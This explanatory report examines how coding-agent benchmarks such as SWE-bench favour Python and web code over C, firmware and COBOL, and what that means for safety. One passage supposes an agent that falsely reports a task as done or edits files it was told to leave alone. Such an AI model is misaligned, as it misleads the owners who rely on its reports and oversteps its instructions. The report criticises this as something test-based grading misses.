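# Coding Benchmarks Skewed Toward Popular Languages, and the Safety of AI Agents in Other Software

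## What coding benchmarks measure and which software they leave out

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and corrects its work over many steps. The model alone only produces text, so a second program, the scaffold, gives it tools and files and runs it in a loop. When the model requests a test run, the scaffold runs the tests and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next change. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that suggests code once.

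Developers and customers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. The most widely quoted benchmarks take their tasks from Python and web projects. But operating systems and browsers depend heavily on C and C++, pumps and cars run on firmware, and some governments still run payroll on decades-old COBOL programs. It is unclear how much an organization that runs such software can learn from an agent's high score on Python tasks.

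### One task, from bug report to score

Many of the quoted scores come from SWE-bench or its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where open-source developers keep their code. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in issues. Developers respond with pull requests, which propose changes to the repository, the project's full set of files. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

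One of them, `django__django-11099`, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the pattern also accepts names ending in a newline, an invisible line break. This happens because the pattern ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final newline.

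The agent starts with the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, in a sealed environment where Django already runs. It has to find the right file, and a careful agent would first write a short script to confirm the bug. It then edits the code and outputs a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The fix that Django's developers adopted changes two lines in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end of the text. This is an easy task because the fix is small, compared with an average of 32.8 lines touched by reference patches in SWE-bench, and because Grosse had already named the file and written out a pattern that would work.

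Grading uses tests that the agent cannot see while it works. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass on the new. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, contains a test of this kind. It runs the validator on the name "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, and fails unless the validator raises an error. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass, so an agent cannot succeed by rejecting every username; "joe" and "René" must remain valid. A task counts as resolved only if the agent's final code passes all the grading tests, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

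In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It received a selection of files and wrote its patch in a single attempt. SWE-agent, which lets a model act, see the result and act again, reached 12.47%, according to SWE-bench's website. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand.

That last figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains the company's decision to stop reporting the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and judged 59.4% of them defective, usually because the tests enforced details or features that the issue never mentioned. It also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. One of its examples is the Django task, whose patch Gemini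 3 Flash reproduced from the task's identifier alone. The score is therefore inaccurate even as a measure of Python skill, because defective tests lower it and memorization raises it. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and scores on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

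Software testers call whatever determines whether a program's behavior is correct an oracle. In SWE-bench the oracle is a test suite, so the score is only as reliable as the tests. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which a model edited the correct function but made it behave as if a setting were always on. One test ran with the setting off and exposed the mistake. Without such a test, the wrong patch could have counted as a success. Popular Python projects tend to have many such tests, which is partly why Jimenez and colleagues chose them. For other software, the oracle may be an old reference program whose output the new one must match, or a physical device.

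### Software outside the Python benchmarks

Jimenez and colleagues listed the restriction to Python as a limitation of their work, and later benchmarks cover more languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, and SWE-bench now offers a multilingual set of 300 tasks in nine. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Much software still has little or no coverage, and it fails in ways that the Django example does not illustrate.

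An image-reading C program, of the kind found in browsers and phones, might open a file that starts by giving the picture's size as 100 by 100 pixels. The program reserves 10,000 bytes, one per pixel, but the rest of the file holds 12,000. If the programmer forgot to compare the two numbers, the program copies all 12,000 bytes and overwrites 2,000 bytes of whatever is next in memory. C allows this because it is a memory-unsafe language, meaning that it lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes well may be able to take over the machine. A test suite of ordinary pictures passes because they never trigger the fault. Developers can also run the program under a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors and similar faults as a program runs, but it won't detect this fault until a test supplies a bad file.

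The best official count of software with memory-unsafe code is *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. Of 172 critical open-source projects, 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and such languages made up 55% of all lines. This code is concentrated in a few projects. The median project had 25 memory-unsafe lines, while the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser each have 25 million lines or more, many of them memory-unsafe. The line count is probably somewhat too high, because two other very large projects on the list, kvm and linux-yocto-contrib, are variants of the kernel's source tree. Teams that work in Python can still depend on memory-unsafe code. CISA traced the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages, and all three relied on components written in memory-unsafe ones.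 CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes these vulnerabilities as a serious risk to national security and critical infrastructure.

Firmware is software that runs on a device's own processor and controls its hardware. García-Carrasco and colleagues give a small example in which a microcontroller (a cheap single-chip computer) reads the water level in a tank and switches a pump. The pump must turn on below a level of 30 and off above 80. Between those levels, it must stay as it was. If no valid reading arrives for more than a second, it must stop. An agent can easily write tests for levels of 25 and 85, see them pass, and never notice that the pump switches off at 50 or keeps running after the sensor fails. Reading the code may not reveal these faults, because they lie in how the program behaves over time as readings arrive late or stop.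 The same kind of control program runs in heating systems, vehicles and medical devices. A count like CISA's would be hard to make for firmware, because most manufacturers keep their firmware private.

Legacy code is old software still in use, often written in languages few people now learn and often with few tests. The standard example is a COBOL payroll program that runs every two weeks, reads each employee's record, computes pay, subtracts tax and insurance, and writes a file of payments. Each amount is stored in a field of fixed width. If a field has room for four digits before the decimal point and the program moves $12,345.67 into it, COBOL drops the leading digit and stores 2,345.67. The run still finishes normally, and the employee is paid $10,000 too little.

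The US Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center processes pay for more than 590,000 federal employees through its *Payroll/Personnel System*. FedScoop reported that an audit by the National Academy of Public Administration criticized the center's continued use of a COBOL-based mainframe system. The mainframe was still in service in March 2026, when the center warned customers of brief interruptions to payroll applications (*Emergency Mainframe Application Expansion*, 2026). In April, the US health department announced that it had retired its own COBOL payroll system (HHS, 2026).

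*Information Technology* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists the 11 federal systems that GAO judged most in need of modernization. Eight of them use outdated languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list, which are 59 and 51 years old, run on COBOL and assembly language. GAO chose the 11 from 69 systems that agencies had nominated as their worst, so the proportion doesn't show how common outdated languages are in federal software in general.

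Vendors make much larger claims about COBOL, and those deserve more suspicion. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) say in *Legacy-Bench* that COBOL, Fortran and Java 7 process trillions in financial settlements every day, but they cite no source. They work for Factory, which sells a coding agent and help with modernization.

A benchmark has a coverage bias when its mix of software differs from the mix people use agents for. For example, suppose an agent resolves 80% of Python tasks and an unknown share *c* of COBOL tasks, and a payroll office's work is 10% Python and 90% COBOL. The agent would then resolve 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × *c* of the office's tasks, which could be anywhere from 8% to 98% depending on *c*.

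A model's coding skill in popular languages probably carries over only partly to other languages. Some of it should carry over, because reading a bug report and finding the right function are similar work in most languages. But models learn languages from examples, and COBOL is usually considered a low-resource language, one with little public code to train on, because banks and governments rarely publish theirs. A company's private language may be a no-resource language, with almost no public code at all. The clearest way to measure how much skill carries over is to use matched tasks, which pose the same problems in several languages, so that a difference in scores can't come from one set of problems being harder.

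### Four things a single score blurs

Even if the payroll office had a resolve rate for COBOL, the office would be using a single number to judge the agent's capability and reliability, the safety of the product and the safety of the agent's conduct.

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed once, and reliable if it succeeds every time. Two agents can both score about 80% on 500 tasks and differ in reliability. Agent A solves the same 400 tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 100, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A team that learns which jobs agent A can handle may rely on it for those, but agent B will get the same job right five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Running each task repeatedly shows this difference. OpenAI ran o3 64 times to look for tasks that the model did not solve consistently. García-Carrasco and colleagues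 repeated each of their firmware tasks three times, and even the best-performing model, GPT-5.4, failed one run in 15 in the main setting.

Safety of the product concerns the harm a faulty program does. On a 500-task benchmark, every failure lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, whether the result is a username with a stray newline or a pump that keeps running after its sensor has failed. An agent's resolve rate can therefore rise while its most dangerous failures remain. Code that passes the tests can also be harmful, as the image program shows, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable performance.

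Safety of conduct concerns whether an agent reports truthfully and stays within its instructions. SWE-bench measures almost none of this, because its grading runs tests on the final code and ignores what the agent wrote about its work. An agent that changed files it was told to leave alone can still pass if the tests pass. An agent that admits it could not get the pump's timeout to work scores zero, the same as one that produces a false success, meaning it reports the task as done although the result is wrong. The difference matters to the tank's owners, who will leave the pump disconnected after the honest report but will probably switch it on after the false one.

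## How benchmarks come to favor Python and web code

The Django username bug could become a benchmark task because the complaint and the developers' own patch and test were public, and the code needed to grade a fix was easy to run. Few bugs meet those conditions. Jimenez and colleagues kept only about one in 40 of the pull requests they collected, even though they had limited the search to popular Python projects. Most of the conditions don't directly concern language, but each one excludes some kinds of software far more often than others.

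### What drops out at each step

The builders of an issue-based benchmark first choose repositories that they may copy and republish. This excludes private code, such as a company's payroll program, the software in a pump controller, or anything written in an in-house language. Among public projects, builders tend to prefer popular, well-tested ones, and a few large projects can then supply most of the tasks. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 Django tasks among SWE-bench's 2,294, or 37%. Another 386 come from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. By purpose, 905 tasks come from web projects (Django, Requests and Flask), 1,026 from scientific and data libraries, and 363 from tools for developers. The original benchmark therefore leans toward Python much more than toward web code.

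A benchmark can include less popular projects and still be limited to Python. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 178 coding benchmarks. One of them, SWEE-Bench, was built with an automated process that drew 885 tasks from 366 projects, all in Python.

Benchmark builders then search each repository's history for merged changes that resolve an issue and change the tests. This works only for projects that keep issues, changes and tests together. Linux kernel developers review patches on mailing lists, so searching GitHub for merged pull requests finds almost nothing from one of the most important C programs. Legacy programs often have no tests. A firmware engineer may confirm a fix by loading it onto a pump and watching the pump run, which leaves no test for a benchmark to reuse.

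The builders then recreate the project's environment, because the grader has to run the project as it was at the time of the bug. They do this in a container, a package that holds a program together with the system files it needs and runs the same way on any suitable server. For a pure Python library, this mostly means installing the right version of Python and a list of dependencies. A C project may also need a particular compiler, the right versions of system libraries and a build script that still works, and a mismatch in any of them can stop the build. Large projects also take longer to grade, because the grader has to recompile at least part of the project for every attempt. A full build of Chromium takes hours on an ordinary computer.

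Firmware and mainframe programs are harder still to put in a container. Firmware needs a compiler for the device's processor, and some vendors sell these compilers under license. Running the firmware also requires the processor itself or a simulator. A COBOL payroll program usually depends on a mainframe's operating system, database and job scheduler, which are licensed products that benchmark developers can't redistribute. GnuCOBOL, a free COBOL compiler, runs on ordinary servers, but it replaces only the mainframe's compiler.

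Once the project runs, the builders test the code before and after the fix, and keep the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. In Python, a bug that a test exercises usually produces a wrong value or an error message, but in C it may produce nothing visible. The extra bytes that the image-reading program copies may land in memory that the test never uses. The test then passes on the faulty code, and the builders discard the task even though the fix closed a hole that an attacker could use. A sanitizer would make the test fail, but only if the builders set one up. Tasks that involve timing faults in firmware can also be lost, because builders usually throw out tests that fail on some runs and pass on others.

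In the more careful benchmarks, people then read the remaining tasks and reject those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 672 coding benchmarks and found that the number of new ones with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. Reviewers have to know the language and preferably the project, and it's easier to hire people who know Python than people who know Fortran.

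Manual checks can also shift the mix of tasks within a language. According to Willison's figures, Django supplies 37% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench and 46% (231 of 500) in SWE-bench Verified, the manually checked subset. The share from scientific and data libraries falls from 45% to 37%. Reviewers may find it easier to judge a bug report about a web form than one about numerical precision, but these counts aren't enough to confirm that.

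### Languages in the published benchmarks

Python appears in 103 of the 178 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, Java in 65, and C or C++ in 60. A benchmark with several languages counts once for each. JavaScript, Go, PHP, C#, TypeScript, Ruby and SQL each appear in 13 to 33 benchmarks, and most other languages appear in fewer than ten.

Python also leads in the larger survey, where Cao and colleagues count 409 benchmarks with Python, 229 with Java and 160 with C++. They put Python's share at 71.5%, which is 409 divided by 572, a total that appears elsewhere in their paper. Python's share of the full 672 benchmarks would be 61%.

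These counts probably understate Python's lead, because they give unused benchmarks the same weight as standard ones. In the papers Wang and colleagues collected, the three most common code-generation benchmarks are HumanEval (62 papers), MBPP (46) and APPS (23), all of which consist of Python problems. Some multilingual benchmarks also began as Python problems. HumanEval-X contains hand translations of HumanEval's 164 problems into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, and MultiPL-E contains automatic translations of HumanEval and MBPP into 18 languages. A translated exercise, such as sorting a list, tests whether a model knows C++ syntax, but not whether it can work with a C++ build system or determine which part of a program should release a block of memory.

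Benchmarks for agents cover an even narrower range of languages. In their survey's tables, Wang and colleagues mark ten benchmarks as suitable for agents. Nine use Python, including two that also use shell scripts, and the tenth covers several languages.

Some issue-based benchmarks have filled part of this gap. SWE-PolyBench covers four widely used languages, with tasks that include bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Multi-SWE-bench covers Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, but not Python. SWE-bench's multilingual set has 44 tasks in Ruby, 43 each in Java, PHP and Rust, 43 in JavaScript and TypeScript combined, 42 in Go, 30 in C and 12 in C++.

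C and C++ together have 42 tasks, about as many as every other group, so the builders probably treated them as one language and aimed for equal numbers. If so, the small C++ count is weak evidence of how hard C++ projects are to build. A score for C++ alone would still be based on only 12 tasks. The set has no tasks in COBOL, Fortran or Ada.

Benchmarks are coming to cover a wider range of languages. Cao and colleagues report a noticeable increase in C and C++ benchmarks between 2024 and 2025. They also count 27 new Rust benchmarks in 2024 and 29 in 2025, compared with only a few in all earlier years.

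### What laboratories reported in autumn 2026

The benchmarks behind the headline scores changed within a few months. R&D World's (2026) June table of the laboratories' own figures still included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. By autumn, both no longer appeared in the coding results in OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, or in Anthropic's product page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

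| Coding benchmark | Reported for | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 (June) | Python only |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 (June) | Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript in the public part |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra (autumn) | TypeScript 35 tasks, Go 34, Python 34, JavaScript 5, Rust 5 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra (autumn) | Not stated in the announcement |
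| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra (autumn) | Not stated in the announcement |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | GPT-6 Astra (autumn) | Not stated in the announcement |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 (autumn) | Not stated on the product page |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 (autumn) | Not stated on the product page |

Neither company lists the languages for any of its autumn coding benchmarks, so a payroll office or pump maker that reads only these pages can't tell whether the scores cover its kind of software. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the dataset's own listing, lists the five languages in DeepSWE, and *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* gives the number of tasks in each.

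Leading benchmarks no longer test only Python, which accounts for 30% of the tasks in DeepSWE, compared with 100% in SWE-bench Verified. But 103 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks are in TypeScript, Go or Python, all common choices for websites and the servers behind them, and none are in C or C++. A language is only a rough guide to what a program does, since developers also write databases and command-line tools in Go, but typical firmware and payroll programs aren't written in any of DeepSWE's five languages.

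DeepSWE is also a useful check on the construction steps, because its builders skipped one. According to AI Engineer (2026), they commissioned new tasks instead of mining old pull requests, and spread them over 91 active repositories, with a median of one task per repository. This prevents a single project from dominating as Django does in SWE-bench, and it removes the need for a history of suitable fixes. The builders still relied on public repositories that run in isolated environments, and the benchmark still has no C or C++ tasks. A shortage of suitable pull requests can't explain that absence, though the builders may simply not have wanted those languages.

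FrontierCode keeps more of the usual method. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes 150 tasks built from real open-source issues, which an agent works on in a container. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by the project's maintainers, for whether the patch is good enough to merge. That standard is stricter than passing tests, but it requires maintainers who are willing to help. Cognition, which made the benchmark, recruited them from 36 "flagship" open-source repositories, according to its post *Introducing FrontierCode*.

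A different design makes unusual languages much easier to include. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, agents write their own version of an existing program, in a language set by the benchmark. For the public leaderboard, they write each of 15 programs twice, generally once in Go and once in Ada, a language common in aircraft and railway systems. This doesn't require an existing Ada project with a good record of issues and tests. The drawback is that agents write new Ada code, while most work on critical software is changing existing code.

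### Where C and C++ lead

Some kinds of benchmark use other languages more often than Python. Wang and colleagues found that C and C++ are the most common languages in benchmarks for software testing, a category that includes vulnerability detection, and that Java is the most common in benchmarks for maintenance. Of the 16 vulnerability-detection benchmarks in their tables, 11 use only C or C++, two use only Python and one uses only Java.

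Most of these 11 benchmarks don't require compiling code, the step that makes C projects awkward for agent benchmarks. Their builders often take a function from a real project as it was before and after a security fix, and a model has to label each version as vulnerable or safe. Wang and colleagues note that code extracted this way is often hard to compile in isolation. FormAI is the only one of the 11 that they list as graded by execution, and its builders avoided the problem by having GPT-3.5 generate C programs that compile on their own. We learn little about agents from the large number of C and C++ benchmarks, because a model can score well on most of them without editing a file or running a test.

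Laboratories now also test agents on attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. In expert-led tests without its production safeguards, the model could also use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code of its choice in hardened browsers. Browsers are written largely in C++, so this is strong evidence that the model understands memory-unsafe code. But an attacker needs only one usable fault, and these tests don't measure whether the model can maintain code without adding any. RedCode, the only security benchmark for agents in Wang and colleagues' tables, uses Python and shell scripts.

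### Popularity and harm

Wang and colleagues observe that the mix of languages in benchmarks closely matches the languages' popularity. This is a good reason for the mix if the aim is to measure how useful an agent will be to a typical developer, since a benchmark with as much COBOL as Python would misrepresent most developers' work.

Benchmark coverage matches language popularity only loosely. JavaScript was the most used language on GitHub for years before Python overtook it in 2024, yet JavaScript appears in at most 33 of the 178 benchmarks, while Python appears in 103. Measures of popularity also tend to rely on public data such as GitHub activity, so a bank's COBOL code barely affects them, however many payments it handles.

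Popularity is a poor guide for judging safety because the harm from a bug depends on what the software does. Suppose that 90% of an agent's tasks are on websites and 10% are on pump controllers, and that it fails 20% of each. If a failure costs $100 on a website and $10,000 on a pump, the expected loss per task is 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 = $18 from websites and 0.1 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $200 from pumps. Pumps then account for 92% of the expected loss but only 10% of the tasks. A benchmark that matched popularity exactly would devote 10% of its tasks to pumps, and one whose builders couldn't run firmware would include no pump tasks.

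These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The official counts at least suggest that critical software uses a different mix of languages from the benchmarks. More than half of the code in the critical open-source projects that CISA counted is in memory-unsafe languages, but C and C++ make up 14% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and none of those in DeepSWE. Neither benchmark includes COBOL or assembly language, which the Treasury systems on GAO's list depend on.

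Lines of code don't measure harm either. This is a reason to add tests for software that many people depend on but few developers work on, which a ranking of languages by popularity will not identify. It is not a reason to test web code less, because popular web code can do great damage, for example by leaking millions of customers' records.

### How the skew can reinforce itself

A task with a working environment and automatic tests is useful for both training and measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the tests grade each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If nobody can build a program in a container or check its behavior automatically, it is as hard to use for this training as for a benchmark. A laboratory that gathers the tasks that are easiest to collect will therefore gather many from Python and web projects,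 and its models will probably improve fastest there. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong this effect is, because laboratories rarely disclose what they train on.

Models' tendency to write Python may add to the skew. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on problems from six benchmarks without naming a programming language. On five of the benchmarks, every model used Python for at least 93.5% of the problems. On the sixth, AixBench, whose reference solutions are in Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku used Java more often than Python, but the other six models still used Python more often.

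Python suits short exercises, so these results might only show that the models chose a suitable language. To check, Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, including a trading platform that must react very quickly, and collected 100 responses per project from each model. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Seven of the eight models used it most for the trading platform, and no model used Rust for any project.

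The models usually didn't use the language they ranked best for a project. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank languages for the same projects, a model's top recommendation matched the language it had used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Because an even sample of GitHub's history would contain a more balanced mix of languages, the researchers suspect that the companies that train models favor Python when they select training data or in later stages of training. They also warn of a feedback loop in which models write a growing share of the public code that later models learn from.

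All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered single prompts instead of working as agents. Professional developers usually say which language they want, and an agent that fixes a bug in an existing C project will write C even if it would otherwise choose another language. The loop should therefore be strongest in new projects whose owners leave the technical decisions to the model. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence from 2026 that coding agents in real repositories use a wider range of libraries. That evidence covers only libraries, so it doesn't show whether a current agent would still start the trading platform in Python.

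## How much results change from one language to another

The models that Twist and colleagues tested usually wrote Python when they could choose the language. Most developers don't leave that choice to the agent, because their project is already in a language such as C++, Rust or Kotlin. They need to know how much an agent's Python score might differ from its performance in their language. Published comparisons differ widely. Some models do about equally well in ten languages, while one solved 64% of a set of problems in Python and 3% of the same set in Rust.

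### Why raw scores mislead

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, solved 68.9% of the Racket problems and 40.3% of the Python problems in *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). On a smaller version of the benchmark, it scored 77.4% in Racket and 56.9% in Python. Racket is used mainly in teaching and research, and there is far less public Racket than Python to learn from, so the Racket problems were probably easier.

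The problems were almost certainly not equally hard in every language. Chou and colleagues used language models to generate 3,920 problems, a little under 200 for each of 20 languages. To remove easy problems, they had a weaker model attempt each one ten times and discarded those it solved every time. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. The weaker model was worse at Racket, so it probably failed many easy Racket problems, which then stayed in the benchmark. If it had a 99% chance of solving an easy problem in Python and a 70% chance in Racket, the filter would discard the Python version 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and the Racket version only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Chou and colleagues suggest this explanation for the high scores in less common languages.

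Their results also show how uneven the sets are. For 88.3% of the Racket problems, at least one of the tested models found a correct solution. For Python the figure was only 63.3%, which is less than Opus 4 alone scored on Racket. No model solved the other 36.7% of the Python problems, which were either very hard or faulty.

The same objection applies to any benchmark that uses different tasks for different languages, including SWE-bench's multilingual set. A low score in C++ may mean that agents are bad at C++ or that the benchmark's builders happened to choose hard C++ projects.

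### The same problems in 12 languages

Matched tasks avoid this difficulty. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) built them for *Multi-LCB* from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark of programming contest problems. Translating such a benchmark usually means translating its tests too, and each translation can introduce mistakes. For example, a one-line Python check that a function returns 10 when given 5 and 2 becomes several lines of Java. *Multi-LCB* instead requires complete programs that read and print text. A test is then just the input "5 2" and the expected output "10", which works in any language.

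The researchers tested 24 open models, which anyone can download, on problems published between February and May 2025. They chose recent problems to reduce the chance that the solutions were in the models' training data. Each model wrote one program per problem without being able to execute it, and the scores are averages over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the three strongest models and by one that did well only in Python.

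| Language | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| C++ | 72.3 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Java | 70.4 | 73.9 | 67.8 | 40.8 |
| Kotlin | 71.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 17.3 |
| JavaScript | 70.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 10.8 |
| TypeScript | 70.3 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 10.5 |
| Rust | 70.5 | 47.7 | 63.1 | 2.8 |
| Ruby | 70.2 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 18.3 |
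| Go | 69.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 11.5 |
| PHP | 66.1 | 69.0 | 61.6 | 15.8 |
| C# | 57.3 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 29.9 |
| Scala | 54.1 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 6.0 |

The size of the gap depends on the model at least as much as on the language. GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, scores between 66% and 72% in ten languages and drops below that range only in C# and Scala. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from Alibaba, leads it by 2.9 points in Python but scores 26 points lower in Rust than in Python, which puts it 22.8 points behind GPT-OSS-120B in Rust. A Rust team that compared the two on Python alone would therefore choose the model that is worse at Rust.

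The three strongest models did about as well in C++ as in Python. Each scored one or two points higher in C++, but differences that small are within the variation between runs. C++ is the usual language of programming contests, so the models have probably seen many solutions of this kind in it. Their scores are much weaker evidence that they could repair a browser than that they can solve contest problems.

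The average score across all 24 models is 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and below 29% in Scala. A few models, such as Nemotron, pull down the averages for most languages other than Python, so a buyer should look at the scores of individual models instead.

Some of the gap between languages comes from problems that a model can solve but doesn't solve on every attempt. When Ivanova and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, Qwen's gap between Python and Rust shrank from 26 points to 8 (83.6% against 75.3%), and GPT-OSS-120B's gap between Python and Scala shrank from 17 points to 5. Retries help a developer only if there is a way to identify the attempt that worked, such as a good test suite.

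These models are now old, and none of them worked as an agent in this test, so they could not see a compiler's error message and fix the line it pointed to. That ability should give an agent an advantage in an unfamiliar language.

### Agents that can run their code

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five newer models on 100 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The models attempted each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which has much less public code than the other three. They ran in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, with up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem, and could see all the tests and run them as often as they liked.

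The table shows how often an agent's program passed every test at some point, even if the agent later broke it or ran out of time. It also shows how many tokens the agent generated compared with when it worked in Python. Tokens are the short pieces of words or code that models read and write, and providers charge for them.

| Model | Solved in Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Output tokens relative to Python: Java | Rust | OCaml |
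|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |

For the three strongest models, success hardly depends on the language, and Sonnet did slightly worse in Python than in the other languages. The main difference is in how many output tokens the models use. Wu and colleagues estimated this by modeling the logarithm of the token count as a baseline for each problem plus an effect for each language, so each ratio compares work on the same problem. GPT-5.5's ratio of 1.36 for Rust means it used about 36% more output tokens than it would have in Python. Gemma's ratios for Java and Rust are too uncertain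 to show a difference, but all the others in the table are statistically significant.

The three open models used more tokens in total on OCaml than on Rust, even though their median OCaml solution was slightly shorter. Much of the extra work went into fixing errors. On one OCaml problem, Gemma got stuck 14 times on code that would not compile and kept resubmitting exact copies of earlier versions. Once it found the error, its original algorithm passed every test. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions in loops like this, 92% had compile errors and 8% gave wrong answers.

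The stronger models often worked problems out in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. Sonnet once spent 23 turns exploring a problem in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first try. This works well when the hard part is finding an algorithm, but it would help less with a bug that exists only in the target language, such as a C program writing past the end of a block of memory.

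Wu and colleagues also made the work easier than usual. The agents started with a working compiler and build setup, and the tests covered everything that mattered. In an ordinary project, an agent may have to repair the build before it can test anything, and the extra tokens could push it past a spending limit before it finishes. Agents would then resolve fewer tasks in the more expensive languages.

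### Changes to large systems

Contest solutions are short, self-contained programs, whereas most professional work involves changing large existing systems. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), the hardest recent test of this kind of work, contains 100 tasks from 29 large open-source projects. In each task, the agent receives an enhancement proposal, the document developers write to describe a major feature before building it. On average, the proposal has about 5,000 words, the project has 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' own implementation changed about 5,500 lines.

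Peng and colleagues tested 28 agents, each combining one of six models with one of five scaffolds. The best agent resolved 14% of the tasks overall. On Python tasks, the best agent resolved 32.0%. The best rates in Java, Go, Rust and a combined C and C++ group were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent resolved a TypeScript task.

Python's apparently large advantage rests on very few tasks. The Python result is 8 tasks out of 25, and the 14.3% in C and C++ is one task out of seven. If we treat the tasks as random samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 54% for Python and from less than 1% to 58% for C and C++. Rust has eight tasks, TypeScript four and C# two. Some agents resolved both C# tasks, but a perfect score on two tasks is very weak evidence of their ability in C#.

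The tasks differ in more than language. Peng and colleagues assign one language to each project, and 18 of the 25 "Python" tasks come from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, whose core is written in C. Some of the Python score may therefore reflect skill in C. Of the 36 Java tasks, 14 come from OpenJDK, which has 7.7 million lines of code, almost six times as many as CPython. An agent that knew Java and Python equally well could still do worse on OpenJDK because of its size.

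The ranking reverses when agents are measured by the share of new-feature tests they passed. Averaged over all 28 agents, that share was 48.5% in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python and 6.0% in Java. This measure gives credit for partial progress, but it counts tests instead of tasks, so one task with many easy tests can raise a whole group's score. With only seven or eight tasks in a group, neither ranking is dependable.

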